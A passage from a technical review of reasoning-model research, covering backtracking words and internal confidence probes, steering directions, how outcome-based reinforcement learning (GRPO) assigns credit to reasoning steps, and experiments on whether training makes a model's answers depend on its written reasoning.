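4. Repeat this across many traces, including ones where the work so far is correct.

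The text before the cut is identical in both groups, and the model draws the next sentence at random given that text, so an earlier mistake can't explain a difference between them. In the invented example with 100 traces, continuations from a cut after the error would succeed 30% of the time with reconsideration and 0% without it, even though traces that contain reconsideration succeed less often overall.

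Revisions should be identified from the next sentence alone, because a judge who reads further and counts only revisions that "resolve a contradiction" will tend to select the successful ones. Cutting the trace again after the expression of doubt can then separate the effect of the doubt from the effect of what follows. In the hexadecimal trace that Bogdan and colleagues resampled, doubting the answer didn't help until the model also wrote a new plan.

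Bogdan and colleagues' resampling, which found that doubt and backtracking had high importance, comes close to this design. But their measure doesn't show whether a change helps or hurts, and the category includes remarks that revise nothing. The full comparison also takes many rollouts. Du and colleagues' figure is 392 per group for a 10-point difference. If the model reconsiders in a fifth of its continuations, getting 392 that reconsider takes about 1,960 rollouts at a single cut, unless researchers pool results from similar cuts.

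Inserting "wait" at a random point tests whether reconsidering helps at moments when the model wouldn't normally do it, rather than whether the model's own revisions help. A fair test would compare "wait" with a neutral word such as "so" inserted at the same points, and give both conditions the same number of tokens. Researchers would need to report results separately for partial solutions that were right and wrong at the point of insertion, because an average over both can hide a benefit to one group and harm to the other.

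## What happens inside the model when it backtracks

Experiments that edit or resample a trace show how the text affects the answer, but not how a word like "wait" relates to the computation behind it. The word could reflect a change that has already happened inside the model, such as a loss of confidence. It could cause a change, since every later token depends on it. Or it could do neither and appear only because the training data contained it in similar places. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers compare revisions with readings of the model's activations, and change the activations to see whether the model backtracks more or less.

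### Revisions and internal confidence

Boppana and colleagues used their answer probes to check whether revisions coincide with uncertainty. In each trace, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the steps where the model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered earlier work. The team then separated the traces in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On the MMLU questions, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this condition.

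| Revisions per step | Consistently confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Revisions were about half as frequent in the confident traces, but R1 still made one every 50 steps in them. These rates don't support the claim in Boppana and colleagues' abstract that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. R1's overall rate was 0.038 revisions per step, which implies that the confident traces contained about 28% of all steps and 15% of all revisions. The remaining traces had most of the revisions, but they also had most of the text. They didn't necessarily contain a large shift either, since a trace in which the probe's reading rose from 85% to 95% would belong to this group.

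The twofold difference could also come from the questions. A hard question may lower the probe's confidence and separately lead the model to try several approaches. Gemini's labeling instructions also listed "Wait" and "Hmm" as signs of a revision, so the count partly measures wording. Kou and colleagues found that a model's labels can even get the direction of a change wrong. They compared two model judges with human experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge's labels also showed a rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

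### Whether the word or the shift comes first

If "wait" reflects an internal change, the change should come first. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer from one step to the next, and checked for revisions in the surrounding ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one, while shifts were hardly more likely after a revision than elsewhere. This is the expected order, but it didn't hold on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

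The results for GPT-OSS are contradictory. The main text describes revisions as coming before shifts on both sets of questions. But in the appendix, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, and the relationship was reversed on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed considerably with the size of the window and the shift. Boppana and colleagues conclude there is no consistent order.

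"Wait" may have different uses at different points. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each occurrence by whether it comes before or after the jump in the probability of the answer. Occurrences before the jump tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning ("Wait, but actually"), while later ones tend to introduce a check ("Wait, but let me double-check"). An average over both uses could easily show no order.

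Even if the change in the probe's reading and the word "wait" came in a consistent order, that would be weak evidence that one causes the other. A calculation that contradicts an earlier result could cause both, a few steps apart and in either order. Changing the activations directly is a better test of causation.

### Finding a direction for backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used a backtracking direction to increase or decrease how often three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters backtracked. Like Zhao and colleagues' direction for step use, this direction is a difference between average activations. GPT-4o marked the passages where the model abandoned its approach, and the team subtracted the average activation over all the traces from the average over these passages, including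 the token just before each one.

On 50 new tasks, adding the direction increased the share of text in which the models backtracked, and subtracting it reduced that share. So the direction has a causal effect. But most of the activations came from the backtracking passages themselves, so the direction might encode the word "wait" rather than whatever leads a model to write it.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. A direction computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the revision, usually around the start of the previous sentence, was better at making the model backtrack than one computed at the revision, so activations that precede a word like "wait" can lead the model to write it. A direction computed from the base Llama model's activations on the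 same traces made the distilled model backtrack about as well as the distilled model's own direction did, although the base model's direction doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but".

Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represents something relevant, perhaps a more abstract concept, and that training on reasoning traces connected this representation to backtracking. This evidence comes from a single model, and the direction is much better at producing backtracking than at predicting it. The direction was active throughout ordinary traces, often without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. Random noise in the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, though the direction had a larger effect. That resembles von Recum and colleagues' finding that models write "wait"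 after unfamiliar text as well as after errors.

One direction probably can't account for every use of "wait". *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies a small set of features in the same distilled model that raise or lower the word's probability. Changing these features led to different kinds of reasoning, including restarting from the beginning, recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

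### Steering with confidence

The backtracking direction comes from examples of backtracking, so its success doesn't show what the model is responding to when it backtracks. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) started from confidence instead. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 Think and Qwen3, both with outcome-based training, and a distilled version of R1. The models gave only one distinct answer in 84–89% of traces, but they stated an answer six to ten times per trace on average. After each statement except the last, the next word was a backtracking word such as "wait" or "but" at least half the time.

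At these points the team added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the model's top choice of number. They used the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings as a confidence direction. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between the last statement of an answer and earlier ones. They pushed the activations at a single token both ways along each direction. The table shows the difference between the two results, using the best version of each direction for each test.

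| Model | Backtracking word, confidence direction | Backtracking word, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 of 9 | 1.1 of 9 |
| Qwen3 | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 of 9 | 1.2 of 9 |
| Distilled R1 | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 of 9 | 0.6 of 9 |

The confidence direction changed the probability of a backtracking word about as much as the commitment direction did, although only the commitment direction was built for that purpose. The commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence, and the two directions are almost perpendicular. A plausible explanation is that confidence is one of the inputs to backtracking, while the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of words. When the researchers translated the commitment direction into vocabulary,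 its backtracking end corresponded to words like "However" and "But". In Olmo 3, the two ends of the confidence direction corresponded to "questionable" and "flawless".

The effect lasted beyond the next word. When the researchers kept pushing the models toward high confidence after an answer, the models wrote 4.2 fewer answer statements and 1,323 fewer tokens on average. Pushing toward low confidence added 4.8 statements and 2,511 tokens. The researchers chose how hard to push so that accuracy stayed roughly constant, so most of the checks they added or removed made no difference to the result.

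Doubt seems to matter more early in a trace. Raising Olmo 3's confidence from the first token lowered its accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 80.8% to 75.8%, while raising it only after 5,000 tokens lowered accuracy to 79.2%. The distilled model's accuracy instead fell more with the delay, from 63.3% to 58.3%, than without it, to 60.8%. These differences could easily be noise, since there were only 30 problems and four traces for each.

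Cheng and colleagues also tried changing the text instead of the activations. Adding a sentence that confidently restated the answer made the models end their reasoning soon after more often than steering at one token did. But a neutral restatement produced 39% to 67% of that effect, so much of it came from repeating the answer rather than from sounding sure. Full-strength steering was better at keeping the models reasoning than adding or substituting an uncertain sentence.

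Steering shows that confidence can control backtracking. To test whether it normally does, the researchers measured the confidence direction in unaltered traces. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, it correlated with whether the model was about to stop (0.49 and 0.64), but in the distilled model it did not (0.00). In all three, higher confidence went with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Outcome-based training may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, but the three models differ in too many other ways to establish this. Models also stop without being confident. Some traces ended with remarks that the model had spent long enough on the problem and would go with its current answer.

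### Whether the model can tell that an answer is right

Confidence is useful for deciding when to backtrack only if it tracks correctness. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to judge whether the intermediate answers in traces from five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B were correct. They split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", had Gemini 2.0 Flash label each intermediate answer right or wrong, and trained the probes on the model's activations at the end of each piece.

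Each probe's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. All the probes scored above 0.7, and the one for the largest distilled Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. The probabilities the probes gave were within 0.10 of the actual share of right answers, on average, in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

The probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but not from mathematics to logic. For the distilled Llama model, a probe trained on grade-school problems scored 0.82 on problems of that kind and 0.56 on logic questions. So there may be no general signal that an answer is right. The scores also pool answers to many different problems, so a probe could do fairly well by recognizing easy problems, where most answers are right, without evaluating the particular answer. Comparing right and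 wrong answers within the same trace would rule this out.

Zhang and colleagues also found a signal before the model had stated the answer. On MATH problems, the probe's accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece to 79% at the end. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would have done nearly as well as the probe did at the end. The ranking score of 0.84 for finished answers is better evidence.

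To test whether the model uses this information, Zhang and colleagues stopped it at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. The distilled Llama model then used 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a 90% threshold, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The team concludes that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information.

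That is fair as a point about efficiency. But the researchers trained the probe with an answer key, so it may combine signals that the model cannot combine itself. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that models act on their confidence to some extent, but not strictly enough to stop at the first answer that is probably right.

### What written doubt adds

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that a model needs to write down its uncertainty even if it already represents it internally. They distinguish reactive corrections, where the model has run into a contradiction or failed check, from proactive ones, where it questions a step although nothing has visibly gone wrong. In two distilled R1 models and two Qwen3 models, 22–35% of successful corrections were proactive. Models without reasoning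 training rarely corrected themselves, and when they did, the correction was usually reactive.

Kim and colleagues tested whether expressing doubt helps models correct their mistakes. They took wrong solutions by the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, cut them off at four points and let the models continue with or without a short expression of doubt. Phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" led to a right answer for around 15% of the wrong solutions. Models continuing from 90% of the way through a solution almost never reached the right answer without such a phrase. An expression of doubt alone worked nearly as well as a statement that the model would recheck its work.

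So written doubt can cause a correction even when it doesn't identify the error. However, the experiment used only wrong solutions, so it couldn't measure how often the same phrase would make a correct one wrong. It also didn't test a neutral phrase for comparison, and any text that delays the final answer near the end of a solution might give the model another chance to correct it.

Uncertainty can influence later text without being written down. The model computes activations from the text so far, and attention lets later tokens use activations from earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues changed the next word by altering activations alone. Kim and colleagues reason that unwritten uncertainty can't influence later text because each new token depends only on the text so far, but this theory goes further than the evidence from the experiment.

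A word like "wait" can partly reflect the model's state and still partly cause what follows, because the model samples its words at random. Suppose a model gives "wait" a probability of 60% after stating an answer. That probability reflects its internal state, including its confidence, but whether "wait" appears is a matter of chance, and the rest of the trace depends on the outcome.

Proactive doubt is an imprecise sign that the reasoning is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' four reasoning models, only 24.4% of proactive doubts came up when the reasoning was wrong, with rates for individual models ranging from 15.8% to 37.3%. Like other checks that usually change nothing, doubt can still be worthwhile at this rate.

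The meaning of the word also changes with training. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without an inserted arithmetic error and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences:

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The trained model caught more errors and also raised more false alarms. If one step in ten contained an error, a "wait" would follow an error about 21% of the time in the base model and 24% in the trained one. Reinforcement learning changed this behavior much less when the developers had first fine-tuned OLMo-3 on examples.

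### Habits that models have before training

OLMo-3's base model wrote "wait" more often after errors even before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues looked for reflection in other base models. They searched 40,000 responses per model for phrases such as "double-check" and also had GPT-4o-mini check the responses for reflection. Nearly all the models showed some reflection. In one response, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in Pascal's triangle. The phrases varied by model family, with "think again" common in Llama models and "re-evaluate" common in Qwen2.5. This explains how Qwen2.5 base models can reflect even though Kou and colleagues found that they almost never wrote "wait".

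Liu and colleagues examined 100 DeepSeek-R1-Zero responses per question and found that reflection doesn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. For nearly half the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. As with other revisions, though, a model may reflect more when its attempt is already going badly.

Reflection may matter more for what a model can learn than for any single answer. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but Qwen2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 about 30%.

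Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and backtracked much more often than Llama. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained these habits. Llama then matched Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning Llama on empty reasoning or placeholder text of the same length left it at 30–35%, so longer output alone didn't help. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones if they contained the habits.

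Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only amplify behavior that already appears in successful attempts. If a model never backtracks, there is no backtracking to reward. Countdown is an especially favorable case, though, because a player can test any combination with simple arithmetic and try another if it fails. Checking a step in a proof is harder, so the same habits might help less there.

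Models can also keep a reasoning habit after they stop writing the words that signal it. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without such remarks until it found the right one. In a separate experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 traces containing "wait", then trained it with GRPO. The word disappeared, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A count of reflective words would have shown a decline in both cases, even though the first model was still searching and the second had become much more accurate.

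## What an outcome reward can and cannot select for

Outcome-based training scores only the answer, so it can shape the text of a trace only through the answers that follow it. The strength of this influence depends on how much the trace already affects the answer.

### Splitting the objective

Let q be a question, S a trace, a an answer and R(a) the reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training tries to raise J, the average reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write J as an average over traces, with an average over answers inside it:

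J = E_S [ E_a [ R(a) ] ]

E stands for an average. The model draws S with probability P(S | q), then draws a with probability P(a | S, q). The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the two, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient has two parts:

∇J = E [ R(a) × ∇ log P(S | q) ] + E [ R(a) × ∇ log P(a | S, q) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's weights that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. The first part, the trace term, raises the probability of traces that were followed by a right answer. The second, the answer term, raises the probability of right answers given the traces that preceded them.

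Now let c(S) be the chance of a right answer after trace S. Averaging over answers turns the trace term into E_S [ c(S) × ∇ log P(S | q) ]. If c(S) has the same value c for every trace, this equals

c × sum over S of ∇P(S | q) = c × ∇(1) = 0

because the probabilities of all possible traces always add up to 1. The reward then carries no information about the trace, and the trace term averages to zero.

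The same identity lets us subtract the average chance of success, c̄, without changing the result. The trace term becomes E_S [ (c(S) − c̄) × ∇ log P(S | q) ], so training favors traces that make a right answer more likely than average and disfavors the rest. Because only the chance of a right answer counts, a step that moves the model from one wrong answer to another doesn't change the expected reward, even though it is decisive by the definition used so far.

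### A group of four rollouts

Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts for a question, two that contain a derivation and two that only restate the question. On an "independent" question, the model is right half the time after either kind of trace. On a "dependent" question, it is right 90% of the time after a derivation and 10% of the time after a restatement. The table lists every possible result with its advantages, calculated as before (reward minus group average, divided by the standard deviation).

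| Right after derivation | Right after restatement | Advantages, derivations | Advantages, restatements | Frequency, independent | Frequency, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | 6.25% | 65.61% |
| 0 | 2 | −1, −1 | +1, +1 | 6.25% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0 | +1.73, −0.58 | −0.58, −0.58 | 12.5% | 14.58% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.58, −0.58 | +1.73, −0.58 | 12.5% | 0.18% |
| 2 | 1 | +0.58, +0.58 | +0.58, −1.73 | 12.5% | 14.58% |
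| 1 | 2 | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, +0.58 | 12.5% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 25% | 3.24% |
| 2 or 0 | same | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 12.5% | 1.62% |

On the independent question, derivations and restatements both have an average advantage of exactly zero. On the dependent question, the average is +0.82 for derivations and −0.82 for restatements. Because the first row occurs in both cases, it takes many groups to tell the two kinds of question apart.

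Accuracy on the independent question can still rise. The answer term makes the right answer more probable after both kinds of trace, so the model's accuracy could go from 50% to 100% without any consistent selection among its traces.

### Both terms change the same weights

The same network writes the trace and the answer, so an update that improves one can change the other as a side effect. The split between them therefore describes where the training pressure comes from, but it isn't enough to predict what the text will look like after training.

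Even when the advantages from random rewards average to zero, a single training run can still gain accuracy by chance. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train a partly trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on arithmetic problems. Across 16 runs on one fixed set of rollouts, accuracy rose from 13.5% to an average of 18%, but the best run ended at 80%. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that advantages from random rewards average to zero, but show that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, still makes the model's output more predictable. Researchers disagree about why random rewards sometimes raise accuracy, and the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as open.

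Zhou and colleagues' method removes some of this noise. When a question has one right answer, they skip the sampled answer and reward each trace with c(S), the probability that the model gives the right answer after that trace. On the independent question, all four rollouts in every group would get the same reward, so every advantage would be zero.

The paper also describes how the answer term could weaken a model's dependence on its trace. Suppose a trace concludes that 7 apples are left when the right answer is 6. Some earlier methods train the model toward "6" at full strength after any trace, including this one, which teaches it to give answers that contradict its reasoning. An outcome reward does this only when the model happens to write 6 after concluding 7. That should be rare at first, but each time it happens, training reinforces both the faulty trace and the mismatch between trace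 and answer.

### Credit for single steps

Although GRPO gives every token of a trace the same advantage, the derivation also works for individual steps. Over many rollouts, the average update to a step's probability depends on how much the step changes the chance of a right answer. Du and colleagues estimate this change by resampling, with the right answer as the target. Outcome-based training therefore selects steps by their total effect on correctness, so a plan that contains no result can receive as much credit as the calculation that completes it.

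The signal for any one step is very noisy, though. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the reward is still 0 or 1, and everything else in the trace affects it too.

Wei and colleagues argue that this shared credit causes overthinking. Early in a GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base, successful rollouts repeated their answer more often than unsuccessful ones for the same question, so the repetition received positive advantages along with the reasoning that had found the answer. But this correlation alone isn't enough to cause overthinking. If a model has just reached the right answer and rechecking doesn't change its chance of success, rollouts that recheck earn the same average reward as rollouts that stop, so the push toward rechecking averages to zero.

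The extra checks must have another cause. They may occasionally fix an error, or they may become more common by chance in a particular run. Because the same weights produce the text before and after the answer, training that strengthens checking before the answer, where it helps, may also strengthen it afterward. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that checking words became more common in both places.

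### Where the trace is needed and where it isn't

The derivation predicts that training will strengthen a model's dependence on its trace most where the model can't answer in a single step. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple task. The input describes two separate chains of points and names the starting point of one, and the model has to name the last point of that chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no model with a fixed number of layers can do this in one step for chains of every length. A one-layer model rewarded only for its final answer still learns to follow the chain point by point.

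An outcome reward selects for better steps only if the training data include enough easy examples, where the start is close to the end. Otherwise the model almost never benefits from a better step, and learning takes exponentially long. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern when trained on systems of equations. Its accuracy on the hardest problems was 52.9% after training on those alone and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties.

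Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove that a model could earn almost the full reward while moving back and forth along the right chain for arbitrarily long. Training still led to the direct route. In their setup, the untrained model sometimes jumps to the other chain, so a long detour probably makes a wrong answer more likely. An outcome reward can thus discourage extra text that causes errors, but not extra text that doesn't affect the answer.

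Where the model can answer directly, c(S) hardly varies, and training puts little pressure on the model to use the trace. Consistent with this, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) reports that on tasks where the trace ended up mattering little, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well when trained without reasoning as with it.

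### How the training algorithm affects length

Traces usually get longer during outcome-based training. Liu and colleagues identify a cause in GRPO's update rule, though researchers often take the added length as a sign that the model is learning to reflect. GRPO divides each trace's contribution to the update by the trace's length. If two wrong traces both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.002 in a 500-token trace but only −0.0002 in a 5,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong traces less than short ones. Among right answers, the division favors short traces.

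These two pressures cancel on average if the trace is unrelated to whether the answer is right. They lengthen traces mainly when the reasoning is already likely to fail, because continuing then spreads the penalty over more tokens.

Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, then compared the corrected algorithm with the original on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Wrong responses became much shorter, and accuracy did not drop. With the original algorithm, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. But responses also grew under the corrected version while the reward was rising, so the bias explains only part of the growth. The team also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, and found the same division in all of them.

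Correcting the bias removes an incentive for long failures but doesn't penalize idle text. A length penalty does this, in its simplest form, by changing the reward to R(a) − λ × (number of tokens), where λ is the penalty per token. With λ = 0.0001, a 300-token check lowers the reward by 0.03, so it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 3 percentage points. In the earlier example of a further check, accuracy rose by 14.5 points when half the answers were already right and by 2.1 points when 90% were. Training would favor the check in the first case and discourage it in the second, even though it improves accuracy in both.

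Wei and colleagues warn that a simple penalty may suppress useful thinking in this way. They instead cut a successful trace soon after the answer can be verified and add the shortened version to the group. The shortened version scores 1, the original scores 0 if it was right, and any wrong rollout scores −1. This shortened traces, mainly after the answer, and preserved accuracy.

A penalty on written tokens also favors a model that does a step internally, when it can, over one that writes the step out. A shorter trace contains less filler, but the answer doesn't necessarily depend more on the trace.

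### Learning at uncertain tokens

Training can select between alternatives only at points where the model sometimes writes something different. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how often this happens, using the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −sum over tokens of p × log p

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Of more than a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's AIME traces, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had high average entropy, while the ends of words and parts of formulas had low entropy.

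The team then trained three base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using either all tokens or only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The lengths below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top fifth | Response length, all tokens | Response length, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
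| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training the smallest model on only the other four-fifths of tokens worked much worse, partly because near-certain tokens contribute little to learning, whatever their role in the solution. When a model writes a token it gave a 99% probability, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a token it gave a 50% probability. The larger models' gains are more informative, though their responses also became longer, which may account for some of the improvement.

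A high-entropy choice may not matter. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model uncertain between "company" and "company's", and uses rollouts to check whether a choice changes what follows. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that line breaks and terms like "sqrt" dominated the top 1% of tokens by entropy. "Wait" and "but" appeared instead among the tokens the model had given the lowest probability.

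*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, ran a more direct test by comparing models before and after training, mainly Qwen2.5-32B. On the trained model's traces, the two versions gave nearly identical predictions at more than 83% of positions after one training recipe and more than 98% after another. With the second recipe, the team let the base model write but took the next token from the trained model wherever their predictions differed enough. Changing about 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to the trained model's 25%. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses lowered accuracy back to 8%.

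These results support the claim that a small minority of tokens accounts for most of what the model learned. They don't support the claim that the base model was uncertain about all of those tokens, because the first recipe, DAPO, also changed predictions the base model had been confident about. The important tokens also don't necessarily look important. Most of the base model's substitutes were plausible continuations, and some seemed interchangeable with the words they replaced, yet they led the trained model to wrong answers.

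## Experiments on whether outcome-based training makes the trace more decisive

In theory, an outcome reward makes a model's answers depend on its trace only where the trace improves the chance of a right answer. Two teams have tested what happens in practice and reached opposing conclusions. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Correlation or Causation* that outcome-based training strengthens the causal link between reasoning and answer. Yu and colleagues report in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that the link weakened on almost half of their tasks. The teams measured different things, and their detailed results conflict less than their conclusions.

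### Random text and biased questions

Fu and colleagues compared five chat models with five reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and three distilled versions of R1. Each model worked on six tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and logic. The team ran two kinds of test:

- They put random content in place of the model's reasoning and measured how far accuracy fell.
- They left the reasoning alone and added a remark to the question such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong.

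A task shows the "ideal pattern" if random text significantly lowers accuracy and the biased question doesn't. If only the biased question lowers accuracy, the reasoning is probably a justification for an answer the model already had.

QwQ-32B and R1 showed the ideal pattern on five of their six tasks, and each distilled model showed it on three. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with the same base as the largest distilled model, also showed it on three. Distillation had made the largest distilled model more accurate without increasing the number of tasks on which it showed the pattern.

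The team also measured the size of each effect by dividing the fall in accuracy by the largest possible fall. Putting random content into R1's written solutions to three-digit multiplications lowered its accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%, an effect of (0.990 − 0.652)/0.990, or 34.1%.

The 83% and 50% figures depend only on whether each effect is statistically significant, not on how large it is. R1 missed the ideal pattern on addition because the bias lowered its accuracy from 99.6% to 97.8%. It achieved the pattern on LogiQA, the civil-service logic questions, although random text lowered its accuracy only from 80.7% to 74.0%. The gap between 83% and 50% also amounts to just two tasks per model. Because these are finished models with different training histories, comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

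### Replacing R1's trace but keeping its solution

After its trace, R1 usually writes a shorter worked solution in its response. Fu and colleagues altered the trace and the solution separately. The 34.1% effect on multiplication came from altering the solution. When they put random content into the trace and kept the solution, accuracy went from 99.0% to 98.8%. Altering the trace had no significant effect on any of R1's six tasks.

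The test measures only the trace's direct effect, so it doesn't show that R1 could have reached the answer without its trace. The solution already contains the trace's results, so the model can still read the answer there. Measuring the total effect would have required scrambling the trace and having R1 write a new solution, which might well have been wrong.

R1's ideal patterns are therefore evidence about its solutions but provide little evidence about whether the trace is decisive. QwQ-32B's trace had a significant direct effect on four of six tasks, so the two models with the best scores use their traces differently at the last step.

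### One small model before and after training

A cleaner test follows one model through training. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO on mathematics problems. The number of tasks with the ideal pattern rose from one to four over 2,000 training steps, and average accuracy rose from 59% to 62%. The effect sizes give a different picture:

| Task | Random text, before | Random text, after | Bias, before | Bias, after |
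|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% | 93.8% | 7.2% | 20.4% |
| Multiplication | 72.3% | 72.4% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 72.9% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9% | 39.2% | 11.2% | 1.5% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.1% | 46.0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| LogiQA | 27.3% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Average | 61.2% | 58.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |

The average effect of the reasoning fell slightly. Three tasks (MATH-500, ProofWriter and LogiQA) gained the ideal pattern because the bias stopped having a significant effect, and on two of them the reasoning also had less effect. Training made this model harder to mislead, but its answers did not depend more on what it wrote than before.

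Another test by the team supports this reading. They added irrelevant facts to MATH-500 problems, such as values for variables that the problem never uses. With these additions, the model lost about 39% of its accuracy before training and about 17% afterward.

The results differed when the team started from the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Averaged over the six tasks, the effect of random text rose from 41% to 65%, and the effect of the bias fell from 56% to 15%. Most of that rise came from addition, where the effect of random text rose from 5% to 98%. A base model that makes little use of its reasoning trace has more room to improve than a chat model that already depends on it.

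### Causal importance on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for their main experiments. They trained it with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles such as rotating matrices, solving small sudokus and finding shortest paths. The trace could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), builds on forced answers. They cut the trace after k tokens and record p_k, the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. With T for the length of the trace:

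CIR = (1/T) × sum over k from 1 to T of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one where the answer has probability p_k and one where it has probability p_T. CIR is zero if the model gives its answer the same probability at every cut as at the end.

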